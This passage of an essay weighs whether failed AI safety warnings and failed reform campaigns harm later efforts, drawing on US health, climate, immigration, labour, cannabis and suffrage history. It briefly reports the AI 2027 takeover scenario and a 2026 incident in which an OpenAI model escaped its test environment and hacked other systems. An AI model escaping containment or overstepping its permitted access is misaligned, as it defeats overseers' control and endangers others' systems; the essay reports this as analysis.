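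But RAND had tested the models of 2023, and Amodei's warning was about those of 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI adopted comparable safeguards for its ChatGPT agent that July. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, and Anthropic was partly vouching for its own forecast. Still, developers began taking burdensome precautions on roughly the schedule Amodei gave, and anyone who dismissed his warning in 2024 did so before the period it covered.

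In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Such a gap is ordinary in forecasts, though pointing it out afterwards can sound like an excuse. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen after 2028. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had.

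As of December 2026, it is too early to call AI 2027 a false alarm, since the year in its title has not begun. The scenario is a hedged warning, but many people heard it as a prediction, a mistake the title encouraged. Honest forecasters should revise their forecasts in public, but doing so also lets critics say that the date keeps moving.

### The dispute over crying wolf

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. This counts against the advocates only if some of them predicted that those systems would be disastrous. One AI safety writer asked on Twitter for examples of specific predictions of catastrophe that had failed, and judged that none of the replies contained one. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of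 them were probably sympathetic to the advocates, so this is weak evidence that no such predictions exist.

The search did find proposals that look worse in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended outside audits and possible pauses for a class of models starting at 10^23 training operations, a level that models already in use had passed. Legislators may remember a proposal to check a system as a prediction that it would fail, even though it isn't one. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* advises listeners to ask what probability the warner gave and whether it was high enough to justify precautions. Warners can make this easier by stating the probability with the proposal, as Bolton and Katok's results would also suggest.

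Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wants society to work much harder on AI safety. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he criticises people who announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was about to arrive. He argues that they gave AI companies free publicity, made governments covet the technology and drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and misinformation. He also fears that nobody will listen when AGI does arrive.

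The first part of this resembles Samin's concern that talk of dangerous capabilities would tempt governments to acquire them, and Marcus offers little evidence for it. He suggests that hype may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, pressed Anthropic so hard over military uses of its models, but a defence department would have reasons to want capable AI anyway. His case also depends on the forecasts having been far too early. In summer 2025 he listed failures in reasoning, planning and chess, and wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists except in menial work. By late 2026 AI models were solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. He expected the remaining weaknesses to last more than three years, so that part of his forecast is also undecided.

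Others argue that every new technology has frightened people. The investor Sarah Guo said at the same conference that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 were angry about overhead wires that had electrocuted people, but neither group seems to have expected the world to end. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly said it was safe. Many of the people warning about AI are experts in the field. They could still be wrong, but earlier panics among laypeople are little evidence either way.

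The millennium bug is harder for either side to use as evidence. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that banks, power grids and aircraft would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years repairing the software, and little went wrong on the day. The episode still became a standard example of needless alarm. An AI law that prevented harm might also come to look unnecessary.

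The strongest general reply to the charge comes from the blog essay cited earlier for its example of weapons for Ukraine. In it, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an untested drug may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. None of these doses does any harm, so the patient ignores the next warning, takes 1,000 mg and dies. If a drug is certain to become toxic at one of ten doses, all equally likely, the first dose has a 10% chance of being the toxic one. After five safe doses, the chance for the sixth has risen to 20%, so the earlier harmless doses are a reason to worry more about the next one.

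This argument holds only if the danger must appear somewhere on the scale. The essay contrasts this case with that of someone who says before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. That outcome doesn't become more likely with each election, so listeners should gradually stop believing her. Applied to AI, the argument shows that earlier safe models don't prove the next one safe, because each is more capable than the last. It doesn't protect the credibility of a forecaster who was highly confident that the danger would appear in a particular model or year. Listeners can reasonably trust that forecaster less and remain just as worried about AI.

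### Has anyone measured the lost trust?

No published study seems to have tracked whether policymakers trusted AI safety advocates less after a particular warning failed. Leicht and Roose both report such a loss of trust and were well placed to notice one, but neither measured it.

The closest research is about the people who give warnings. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers and AI researchers. The studies found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happens. People were more reluctant when they would be the only one giving the warning, or when there was little objective evidence for the risk. Both conditions often held for early warnings about AI.

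This shows that people fear damage to their reputations, though the real damage may be larger or smaller than they fear. The tornado surveys are some evidence that listeners forgive more than warners expect. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts give warnings anonymously. That would protect the experts, but officials could no longer check an individual's record, which they need to tell a careful forecaster from a careless one.

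AI 2027 could be used to measure directly how much a failed forecast damages credibility. Researchers could ask legislators' staff now how much they trust several named safety groups, then ask the same people again in early 2028. If the scenario's main events have not happened by then, trust in its authors should have fallen most. If trust has fallen similarly in groups that never endorsed its timeline, that would mean one group's forecast had damaged the whole movement.

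### When events catch up with a warning

Weather services regain credibility after false alarms when a storm arrives. Something somewhat similar happened with AI in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. The Engagious dial tests suggest that the incident made the danger more believable, but the firm did not report whether it also improved people's opinion of those who had warned of the danger.

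Progress in AI can restore the credibility of people who warned about it, even without an accident. In mid-2023, some researchers who shared the concern about extinction worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. They thought that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, the politicians who had spoken up would look silly just as the real danger approached. Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would think the alarm foolish. Three years later, the second group seems closer to right, at least about AI's progress.

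Some critics have changed their minds. In 2015 a journalist complained that speculation about AI was distracting a charitable movement. In 2026 he wrote that he had been plainly wrong, and that he now had much more trust in the people who had made those early predictions. He had since gone to work for a foundation that funds AI safety, so he is not a typical sceptic. One reader who replied had also expected AI to come to nothing and admitted the mistake, but still doubted that the safety movement had made AI any safer.

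A legislator deciding how to vote needs to believe both that advocates are right about where AI is heading and that their bills would help. Events can confirm the first without confirming the second. Lost trust may also be slow to recover, since the psychologist Paul Slovic found that people give more weight to events that destroy trust than to events that build it. Vague warnings are harder to disprove, but advocates who gave a date and a probability can claim much more credit when the danger appears, because others can check what they said.

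## Major United States reforms that failed, and how long the next attempt took

In the United States, more than a decade can pass between a failed reform and the next serious attempt. Some of the best-known examples since the 1940s are in health insurance, climate policy, immigration and labour law.

| Reform and year it failed | Next serious attempt | Law that eventually passed |
|---|---|---|
| Truman's health insurance, 1950 | 1957 (7 years) | Medicare, 1965 (15 years) |
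| Clinton's health plan, 1994 | 2009 (15 years) | Affordable Care Act, 2010 (16 years) |
| Cap-and-trade, 2010 | 2021 (11 years) | Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 (12 years) |
| Immigration, 2007 | 2013 (6 years) | None |
| Immigration, 2014 | 2021 (7 years) | None |
| Labour law, 1978 | 1991 (13 years) | None |
| Labour law, 2009 | 2019 (10 years) | None |

The length of these gaps depends on what counts as the same reform. Truman wanted to insure nearly everyone, while Medicare insured people over 65. If Medicare ended the wait after Truman's defeat, then the children's health insurance programme of 1997 arguably ended the wait after Clinton's, shortening it from 16 years to three. If only a law aimed at nearly everyone counts, the wait after Truman's defeat lasted 60 years.

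### Truman's plan and Medicare

In November 1945 President Harry Truman asked Congress for national health insurance. According to *The Evolution of Medicare*, an official history from the Social Security Administration, his bill never got out of committee, even after he won re-election in 1948 and his party regained Congress. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation, responded to the election by charging each member $25 and hiring a public relations firm. The AMA put $4.5 million into a campaign against the bill, and within about a year 1,829 organisations had endorsed its position. By the 1950 election many candidates were avoiding the issue.

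The AMA won, and its campaign also promoted private insurance. Alsan and Neberai (2024) studied the campaign's effects in *Why Doesn’t the United States Have National Health Insurance?* In an earlier version, they estimated that exposure one standard deviation higher explained about 20% of the rise in private enrolment and a similar fall in support for national insurance. The official history puts private coverage at a quarter of the population in 1946 and about 60% in 1950, so a fifth of the rise would be about seven percentage points. Alsan and Neberai also found that members of Congress adopted the campaign's language.

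This is the best evidence of an option cost in any of the four policy areas. The AMA raised the money to fight this bill, and people who already had private insurance stood to gain less from a public plan. Washington Monthly's *Sisyphus Gets to the Top* (2011), a review of a book by the sociologist Paul Starr, describes how liberals responded to Truman's defeat with choices that had permanent and largely unintended consequences. Over the next two decades the country settled on insurance through employers, with separate public programmes for groups such as the elderly. By 1993 most middle-class workers had insurance they were afraid of losing.

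But private insurance was already spreading for other reasons. Wartime wage controls and tax rules had encouraged employers to offer it, and unions bargained for it. The opposition was also older than Truman's bill. *The Time is Never Ripe* (Skocpol, 1995) recounts that Franklin Roosevelt left health insurance out of the Social Security Act of 1935 because he feared the AMA would sink the whole bill. Historians reviewed in *The Fair Deal Universal Health Care Proposals* mostly blame organised medicine, Republicans and members of Truman's own party for the defeat. Even after 1948, the plan had no clear majority in Congress.

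The public turned against it, though by how much is uncertain. The official history reports that support in Gallup's polls fell from 59% in 1943 to 51% in late 1949. The Truman Library Institute's *Signing of the Medicare and Medicaid Act of 1965* puts support at 24% by October 1950. So steep a fall within a year could partly reflect a change in the poll question.

After the 1950 election, Truman's officials turned to the narrower idea of insuring only people who received Social Security. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Fourth Round*, a public health official had suggested this in 1937, but nobody had pursued it. A bill along these lines reached Congress in August 1957, according to a timeline in The New Republic. Congress passed Medicare eight years later, along with Medicaid for the poor.

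The American Prospect's *Abandoned Surgery* notes that the main business lobbies opposed both Truman's plan and Medicare. Medicare passed after the landslide of 1964 gave Democrats about two-thirds of the House. Reformers had learned from the earlier failure to ask for less, but they still had to wait until they had enough votes.

Reformers might have had part of this sooner. In 1946 Senator Robert Taft proposed $200 million in grants to help states buy private insurance for people who could not afford care. The AMA unofficially liked the idea, but Truman's administration opposed it, partly because it might delay universal insurance. Refusing a compromise therefore caused some of the reformers' losses in these years, as Leicht fears it did for AI safety advocates with the Great American AI Act.

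### Clinton's plan and the Affordable Care Act

Bill Clinton proposed in September 1993 to insure every American through competing private plans, with new regional bodies called health alliances to organise the market. Public support fell from 71% to 43% within twelve months, according to *What Happened to Americans' Support for the Clinton Health Plan?* (1995). In one poll, only a quarter of Americans said they knew what a health alliance was. Congress abandoned the effort in 1994 without passing a bill, and that November Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years.

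Skocpol traces how opposition to Clinton's health plan spread. In December 1993 the Republican strategist William Kristol urged his party to defeat the plan outright instead of bargaining over it. The US Chamber of Commerce and the AMA had been willing to negotiate but backed away under pressure from conservatives. Interest groups spent more than $100 million trying to influence the outcome. Skocpol thought the plan would have been vulnerable however well Clinton explained it, because it threatened organised groups and insured families with new regulations and offered them little in return.

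Writing within about a year of the defeat, she also thought that supporters of universal insurance had "very possibly" just lost their last opportunity. Fifteen years later Congress passed the Affordable Care Act. Observers who judged the effects of the SB 1047 veto within months could easily repeat this leading scholar's mistake of fearing that a temporary setback was permanent.

The plan's failure may have delayed reform by costing Democrats seats. They lost 54 House seats in 1994, and Skocpol argues that the health plan contributed to the loss. But they lost 63 in 2010, after the Affordable Care Act had passed, and Donnelly and Rochefort (2012) point out in *The Lessons of "Lesson Drawing"* that voters punished the party more severely after it succeeded than after it failed. A president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections, and trying to overhaul health care may make the loss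 worse whether or not the bill passes.

Legislators were still willing to take up the subject after the defeat. In 1996 Congress restricted insurers' ability to refuse coverage for existing illnesses, and in 1997 it created the children's programme. Republicans controlled both houses at the time, and they accepted these smaller measures because most people's insurance stayed the same. The defeat therefore prevented broad reform for much longer than it prevented smaller changes.

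Reformers then spent years preparing for another attempt. Starr (1995), who had helped to design Clinton's plan, advised the next reformers in *What Happened to Health Care Reform?* to be "faster, smaller". *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) describes two practical changes. The Congressional Budget Office, which had scared off moderate Democrats by describing parts of Clinton's plan as taxes, worked out in advance how it would assess a new bill. Donors helped fund Health Care for America Now, a coalition that had $47 million to spend over two years and planned to organise in all fifty states.

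Barack Obama's team tried to avoid Clinton's mistakes by letting Congress write the bill, bargaining with insurers early and promising people that they could keep their existing plans. Donnelly and Rochefort argue that several of these changes achieved little or backfired. Obama wanted Congress to draft the bill and to move quickly, but it could not do both. Months of courting Republicans produced no Republican votes for the final bill. Insurers publicly supported reform while channelling $10 million to $20 million to the Chamber of Commerce for advertisements against the bills.

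Opponents had learned from 1994 too. Kristol again told Republicans not to compromise, and the nickname "Obamacare" echoed the earlier "Hillarycare". A simpler explanation for the different result is that Democrats had as many as 60 senators during the second fight, compared with 57 at the start of 1993.

This case partly supports each side in the dispute between Leicht and Green-Lowe over whether a failed bill leaves more opposition behind. Republicans were more united against reform in 2009 than at the start of Clinton's campaign. But the AMA, which had led the fight against Truman's plan, endorsed Obama's bill.

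### Cap-and-trade and clean-energy subsidies

A cap-and-trade system limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Its supporters never came close to the 60 votes they needed in the Senate, and the Democratic leader there gave up on the bill in July 2010.

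Skocpol argues that the attempt did much to mobilise its opponents and strengthen them for later fights. Conservative activists of the Tea Party movement confronted the bill's supporters at public meetings. In the 2010 primaries they helped defeat Republicans they considered too moderate, including Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap-and-trade. Politicians learned from these defeats that supporting climate legislation could end their careers. Fred Upton of Michigan, who wanted to chair the House energy committee, renounced his earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem.

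Skocpol's evidence shows opposition hardening from 2007, two years before Waxman-Markey passed the House, which weakens the case that the bill's failure caused it. In February 2007 Fox News began to present climate science as a hoax. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming peaked at 41% the next month, and by 2008 scepticism had risen sharply among Republican voters. John McCain, who had sponsored earlier cap-and-trade bills, moved towards his party's leaders on environmental votes in 2007. Skocpol concludes that the failure "both expressed and deepened power imbalances", but the evidence is stronger that it expressed them.

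Castle's defeat is also poor evidence that the bill's failure did harm. Activists objected to his support for the bill, and they would have had at least as much reason to be angry if it had become law. His defeat may show that the attempt to pass the bill hurt him, but a better-run campaign would not have prevented that by winning.

The contrast with health reform suggests that reformers can learn more from failure than from success. Climate groups had seen Congress adopt emissions trading for acid rain in 1990 with support from both parties, so they planned another bargain among business leaders, environmental organisations and moderate Republicans, whose numbers were shrinking. Health reformers had a humiliating defeat to study and paid more attention to organising outside Washington. Two campaigns are too few to establish a rule, and climate advocates could also have taken warning from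 their own bills, which failed in the Senate in 2003, 2005 and 2008 with 43, 38 and 48 votes.

The next big attempt began in 2021 and ended with the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. It offered roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, largely as tax credits and other subsidies, and set no national carbon price. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes, using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority.

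The shift from carbon pricing to subsidies is the clearest case of a failure discrediting a policy design. Opponents had called cap-and-trade an energy tax, and Democrats did not want to defend it again. But some environmentalists had already preferred subsidies, and the 2009 economic stimulus law had spent heavily on clean energy. Solar power and batteries also became much cheaper over the following decade, which made subsidies more attractive regardless of Waxman-Markey's failure. Subsidies did not win over opponents either, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the tax credits.

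### Immigration

The immigration bills of 2007 and 2013 would have given legal status to most people living in the country illegally, while tightening border enforcement. In June 2007, 46 senators voted to end debate on the first bill, 14 fewer than needed. So many people called the Senate that its telephone system failed. Groups such as NumbersUSA, which organised much of the calling, gained members and a proven tactic.

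The next immigration bill passed the Senate in June 2013 by 68 votes to 32, which suggests that the 2007 defeat had not made legislators much more afraid of the subject. This time the Chamber of Commerce and the main union federation had agreed beforehand on rules for temporary workers, an issue that had divided supporters in 2007. Republicans had also just lost a presidential election, and a party review had recommended that they support immigration reform.

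House Republican leaders never brought the bill to a vote. In June 2014 one of them, Eric Cantor, unexpectedly lost his primary to a challenger who had attacked him over immigration, and the bill's remaining chances disappeared. Lindsey Graham, who had helped write the bill, won his primary in South Carolina the same day, but politicians and journalists remembered Cantor's defeat. Legislators can draw the wrong lesson from a famous defeat, so fear may delay reform even when their seats are in little danger.

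Most House Republicans had reason to worry about primaries before the 2013 bill appeared. Skocpol notes that, after the 2012 election, all but about half a dozen of them represented districts with a Republican majority, where the main threat came from the right. The risk of a primary challenge helped stop the 2013 bill, and it would have slowed the next one even if nobody had tried in 2013. Joe Biden proposed a new bill on his first day in office in 2021, but it never came to a vote in the evenly split Senate.

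### Labour law

The 1978 labour bill would have sped up workplace votes on unionizing and raised penalties for employers who broke labour law. It passed the House easily and had President Jimmy Carter's support. In the Senate, supporters tried six times to end debate and failed each time, once by only two votes.

This case is the best example of a coalition left over from an earlier fight. In 1977 business groups joined forces against a bill to let unions picket whole construction sites. Unions had expected to win, but the House narrowly rejected the bill. The same alliance then fought the larger labour bill. Leicht expects something similar after a failed AI bill. However, large employers had been building up their lobbying in Washington since the early 1970s, and the labour bill threatened them enough that they would probably have organised anyway.

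Unions next tried a narrower measure, a bill to stop employers permanently replacing strikers. The House passed it in 1991 and again in 1993, but opponents blocked it in the Senate both times. A broader proposal, the Employee Free Choice Act, would have let workers form a union by collecting signatures from a majority, without an election. It passed the House in 2007 and won 51 votes in the Senate, when President George W. Bush was certain to veto it. In 2009 President Barack Obama was ready to sign it, but several Democratic senators withdrew their support and it never reached a vote. Supporting the bill in 2007 had carried little risk for senators, and the vote that year had given business groups two years' notice.

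The later Protecting the Right to Organize Act, introduced in 2019, has passed the House twice but stalled in the Senate. Union membership had already fallen from about 20% of American employees in 1983 to 12% in 2009, which left unions with less money and fewer voters to offer politicians.

The failed attempt did not cause this decline. Unions might have shrunk more slowly if the 1978 bill had passed, but they would also have missed that benefit if they had never tried. Histories of defeated reforms often compare failing with winning when they should compare it with not trying. Discussions of climate policy make the same mistake when they blame a failed cap-and-trade vote for the emissions the policy would have prevented, since those emissions would also have occurred without a vote.

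### Why a long gap can mislead

Looking only at failed reforms creates a selection problem. Reforms with powerful opponents fail more often, and they would have taken longer to pass even if the first attempt had not failed.

Suppose there are 100 possible reforms, half with strong opponents and half with weak ones. First attempts fail 90% of the time against strong opponents and 40% of the time against weak ones. A law then takes another 25 years on average against strong opponents and five years against weak ones, whether or not anyone has tried before, so failure does no damage in this example.

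If advocates attempt all 100 reforms, 65 fail, 45 of them against strong opponents and 20 against weak ones. The average wait after a failure is (45 × 25 + 20 × 5) / 65, or about 19 years. If nobody attempts any of them, the average wait from the same date is 15 years. The difference of almost four years comes entirely from the larger share of strong opponents among the failures, but a historian who compared failed reforms with untried ones would conclude that failure had caused it.

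Comparing reforms that faced equally strong opposition would solve this, but nobody can measure that strength well enough to be sure that two reforms match. The vote is a poor measure because legislators abandon a bill once they expect it to lose.

Reformers also wait for favorable political conditions, which lengthens the gap between attempts. Since 1945 Democrats have held the presidency and both houses of Congress only in 1945–46, 1949–52, 1961–68, 1977–80, 1993–94, 2009–10 and 2021–22. Medicare, the Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act all passed in these periods. After Clinton's health plan failed, Democrats waited 14 years to regain unified control and began work on health reform within weeks. After cap-and-trade failed, they waited ten years and again began almost at once, so most of both gaps was time without unified control.

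Seven failures are also too few to separate the possible causes, which include lost seats, recession, the Senate's 60-vote rule and the growing distance between the parties. The failures are not all independent, since cap-and-trade and the second labour bill failed in the same Congress. Hacker (2001), in *Learning from Defeat?*, warned that scholars had drawn hasty and weakly supported lessons from the collapse of Clinton's plan, and recommended more careful comparison and more thought about what would otherwise have happened. Gordon (2003), in *Dead on Arrival*, complained that studies of single episodes add little to our understanding of American social policy as a whole.

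People also remember the failures that lasted. President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990 and signed a similar one the next year. He vetoed family leave in 1990 and 1992, and Clinton signed it in February 1993. Hardly anyone now thinks of either as a failed reform, so neither tends to appear in lists like the one above. Family leave became law within weeks of Bush's departure, which suggests that the vetoes had done little harm and that Bush had been the obstacle. (State ballot measures and court cases supply many more examples of causes that lost before they won.)

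### When the failure itself would explain the gap

A failed attempt can explain the wait for the next one only if it made conditions for reform worse. The AMA's campaign is the closest example, since the AMA ran it in response to Truman's bill and it helped private insurance take hold. But Green-Lowe could reply that the AMA would have run the same campaign against a first bill in 1957. The damage counts as an option cost only if reformers who waited would have faced a weaker campaign or a public with less to lose. Private insurance was spreading quickly, so waiting might have made their position worse.

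The damage would also have to outlast the original obstacle. Democrats returned to health care without hesitation in 2009, when they had the votes again, and to climate just as quickly in 2021, which suggests that the earlier failures had not scared them away. Immigration fits the idea of lasting damage better. Democrats had large majorities in 2009 and 2010 but never brought a comprehensive bill to a vote, although they did vote on a smaller one for people brought to the country as children, which the Senate narrowly blocked. They were also dealing with a financial crisis, health care and climate, so fear left by the 2007 defeat is only one possible reason.

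Finally, if the memory of failure discourages new attempts, legislators who lived through a defeat should be more reluctant to try again than newcomers with similar views and voters. If both groups are equally reluctant, the reason is more likely to be their districts or their party. A handful of famous bills can't settle this, but statistical studies that compare many narrow wins and losses come closer.

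## Campaigns that lost before they won

California voters rejected legal cannabis in 2010 and approved it in 2016. New York's voters, then all men, refused women the vote in 1915 and granted it two years later. Campaigners cite histories like these as examples of "losing forward", which means running a campaign so that even a defeat leaves it with more members, allies, skill or public support. If defeats usually helped the next attempt, d in the break-even formula would be negative and advocates should nearly always try. But a win after a loss doesn't show that the loss helped, since the cause might have won just as soon if nobody had tried earlier.

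### What a defeat can leave behind

A 2019 column in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, makes the campaigner's case that a good losing campaign attracts activists, trains the people who work on it, wins support for its issues and builds networks that the next candidate can use. Its staff may also gain a donor list and learn which arguments worked and how their opponents are likely to attack. If the defeat was in a legislature, they know which members voted yes, and those members now have that vote to defend.

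Defeat can also make a proposal familiar. The political scientist John Kingdon called this "softening up" in his 1984 book on how governments choose what to work on. University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces a passage in which specialists circulate papers, hold hearings and introduce bills, then amend their proposals in response to the reaction and try again, often for years. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that Kingdon contrasts this slow work with the speed at which an issue can reach the top of the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that either a crisis or a well-placed advocate can open a policy window. In both cases there is little time to draft a proposal from scratch.

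Kingdon's account supports the value of early work more clearly than the value of early defeats, because a hearing or a circulated draft can make legislators more receptive to a proposal without a lost vote.

### Cannabis in California

Proposition 19, the 2010 measure, would have let adults possess up to an ounce of cannabis and grow a small plot. Richard Lee, a medical-marijuana entrepreneur in Oakland, had the idea and paid for much of the campaign. According to a Cato Institute account, the Drug Policy Alliance, a national reform group, helped draft the measure but doubted the timing, and two of the richest donors gave only in the last days. The measure got 46.5% of the vote.

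Opponents had found weak points in the text of Proposition 19. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 19* (2010) explained to state senators and assembly members that the measure allowed cities and counties to regulate and tax sales but did not require them to, so nobody knew what system would result. The Los Angeles Times' *Business groups amp up campaign against marijuana legalization* describes the California Chamber of Commerce warning that employers would have to prove a worker was actually impaired before acting. A month before the election, the governor signed a law that made possessing a small amount roughly as serious as a traffic offence. Lauder and Schleuss, in *The last time California tried to legalize weed it failed*, suggest that this eroded support for the proposition. It is plausible but unproven that the coming vote had encouraged legislators to pass that law. If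 it had, the campaign won a concession that helped to defeat it.

The day after Proposition 19 lost, the campaign's spokeswoman, Dale Sky Jones, said it would try to keep its union, black and Latino supporters together. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 19 backers plan new marijuana legalization effort* (2010) quotes her as saying, "We don't have to start from scratch." NORML's *It's Not A Matter of 'Should We Legalize Marijuana'* (2010) describes a post-election poll in which voters favoured legalisation in general by 49% to 41%. A quarter of those who had voted on Proposition 19 had considered voting the other way. Peter Lewis, a philanthropist who had given to the campaign, paid for research into what had gone wrong.

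By late 2013 Lewis's advisers and the Drug Policy Alliance were drafting a new measure, and a poll put its likely support in the mid-50s, but they shelved it in February 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *California ballot measure on pot legalization delayed until 2016* (2014) gives their reasons. Lewis had died, they were short of money, and they wanted more time to talk to police and health officials. Presidential elections also bring out more young voters. So the best-known recent case of a campaign that lost before it won includes a decision to hold back a measure that was ahead in the polls. These reformers knew when their next good opportunity would come, which advocates of AI laws usually don't.

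Gavin Newsom, then California's lieutenant governor, formed a commission with the American Civil Liberties Union. In July 2015 it published 58 recommendations on how to legalise cannabis, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Proposition 64, which went to voters in 2016, differed from its predecessor on most of the points that opponents had attacked.

| | Proposition 19 (2010) | Proposition 64 (2016) |
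|---|---|---|
| Regulation of sellers | Optional, mostly local | State licences, with local bans allowed |
| Taxes | Optional | 15% state tax on retail sales, plus a tax on growers |
| Use of the revenue | Not specified | Mostly youth programmes, environmental repair and public safety |
| Campaign money | About $4 million | More than $22 million |
| Yes vote | 46.5% | 57.1% |

The tax and licensing rules come from the California Attorney General's *Proposition 64 Marijuana Legalization*, and the later fundraising total comes from Roberts's *Gavin Newsom*. Newsom told Roberts on election night that without Proposition 19 there would have been no legalisation in Washington State or Colorado, which both voted for it in 2012. That seems to give Proposition 19 too much credit, since Colorado's campaigners had already lost their own legalisation vote in 2006 and hardly needed California's example.

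Support for legalisation was also rising nationally. Baldassare (2016), who directed a long-running California poll, notes that national surveys first found steady majorities for legalisation in 2013, and that the 2016 electorate was larger and more liberal than the one in 2010. Gallup put national support at 46% in 2010 and 60% in 2016, a rise of 14 points, compared with 10.6 points between the two California votes. That leaves little of California's gain for the lessons of 2010 to explain. Those lessons may still have made a small difference, because Proposition 19 lost its early poll lead after its opponents campaigned against it, while Proposition 64 kept its lead.

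Oregon's two votes on legalizing marijuana are a test of whether a clumsy attempt does harm. In 2012, about 47% of voters supported a rambling measure that traced marijuana to a verse in Genesis. Two years later, voters passed a better one. Any damage the first measure did was too small to stop a cause that was gaining support anyway.

### A carbon price in Washington State

Washington state's legislature first failed to put a price on carbon in 2009, when a bill died even after its sponsors had given up most of its substance, according to Grist's *After a decade of failures, Washington state passes a cap on carbon*. Republicans then blocked a plan from Governor Jay Inslee in 2014, and a judge stopped his attempt to act without them the next year, according to the Sightline Institute, a Seattle research group.

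Advocates then turned to ballot initiatives. Initiative 732, in 2016, would have taxed carbon and returned the money mainly through a lower sales tax, which was meant to appeal to conservatives. It divided environmentalists, many of whom wanted to spend the money on clean energy and poorer communities, and it got about 41% of the vote. Initiative 1631, in 2018, would have spent the money in those ways, and environmental, labour and social justice groups backed it. Oil companies spent around $30 million against it, and it got about 43%. Uniting the coalition had apparently gained only two or three points, though the electorates were different.

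The advocates then went back to the legislature, which passed a requirement for 100% clean electricity by 2045 and then, in 2021, the Climate Commitment Act. The act set up a cap-and-trade system, which prices carbon without a direct tax. Canary Media points out that the act added a carbon price to a set of rules for particular industries, whereas the initiatives had made the price the main policy.

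Not all of the 2018 coalition supported the 2021 bill. Front and Centered, an alliance of communities of colour that had helped to lead the campaign for Initiative 1631, opposed it. So did some progressive legislators, who thought big companies would abuse a permit market, as InvestigateWest's *Behold Washington's 'new beginning' in its fight against climate change* reports. Some large polluters backed the bill, including BP, which had spent more than $10 million to defeat Initiative 1631. BP's support for a different version of the policy three years later is evidence against the idea that opponents, once organised, stay opposed.

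It is less clear that the defeats taught the winners much. The 2021 act's sponsor, Senator Reuven Carlyle, said that he and his colleagues had tried to learn from the problems of California's permit market, an enacted program rather than a defeated one, according to a later article from the Sightline Institute. They also had more votes. Democrats took control of the state senate in a special election in November 2017, and a carbon tax fell a few votes short there in early 2018. Democrats gained more seats that November, on the day Initiative 1631 lost, and the 2021 act passed without any Republican votes.

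In 2024 opponents put a repeal of the act on the ballot. According to Hu's *Washington voters uphold the state's pioneering climate law*, it would also have banned any future carbon price in the state. It lost by 62% to 38%. Most people had also voted no on the carbon price in 2016 and 2018, though supporters of the act took the 2024 result as a great shift in opinion since 2018. Voters who are unsure about a measure often reject it, which hurt the carbon price in the first two votes and protected it in the third. The act's defenders also spent about $8.7 million on television, against $850,000 for the other side, according to The Columbian's *WA natural gas measure still close*. Some of the 62% surely reflects real support, but comparing it with the earlier votes can't show how much.

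### Women's suffrage in New York

In November 1915, New York voters rejected an amendment to the state constitution that would have let women vote, with about 42% in favor. Within days, suffragists met at Cooper Union in Manhattan and pledged $100,000 for another campaign. The same proposal passed in November 1917 with about 54% of the vote.

Their organisation survived almost intact. Carrie Chapman Catt had modelled it on a political party, with a leader for each district and captains under them. When Catt left to run the national movement, Vira Whitehouse took over in New York and kept the same structure. A common argument in 1915 had been that most women did not want the vote. Canvassers answered it by collecting the signatures of more than a million women who did.

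The United States had also entered the First World War, so suffragists could point to women's war work, and Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine in New York City, had stopped opposing them. The city supplied the winning margin, while the rest of the state voted narrowly against. Tammany's leaders may have changed their position partly because more than half a million men had voted yes in 1915. If so, this is the best example here of a failed campaign helping a later one succeed.

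Three other states rejected suffrage in 1915: Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania's suffragists won about 47% of the vote, more than New York's, and probably had as much to build on. But the constitutions of Pennsylvania and New Jersey allowed amendments to go to the voters only once every five years, and none of the three states voted on suffrage again before the Nineteenth Amendment settled the matter nationally in 1920.

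### Losing in court

A lost lawsuit can make the loser's legal position worse, which a lost vote usually can't. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a Georgia law that made gay sex a crime. Before *Lawrence v. Texas* overturned the ruling in 2003, other courts relied on it. In 1987, a federal appeals court rejected a discrimination claim from a woman who said the FBI had refused to hire her because she was a lesbian. The judges reasoned that if a state could punish the conduct, the government could hardly be forbidden to discriminate against people because of it.

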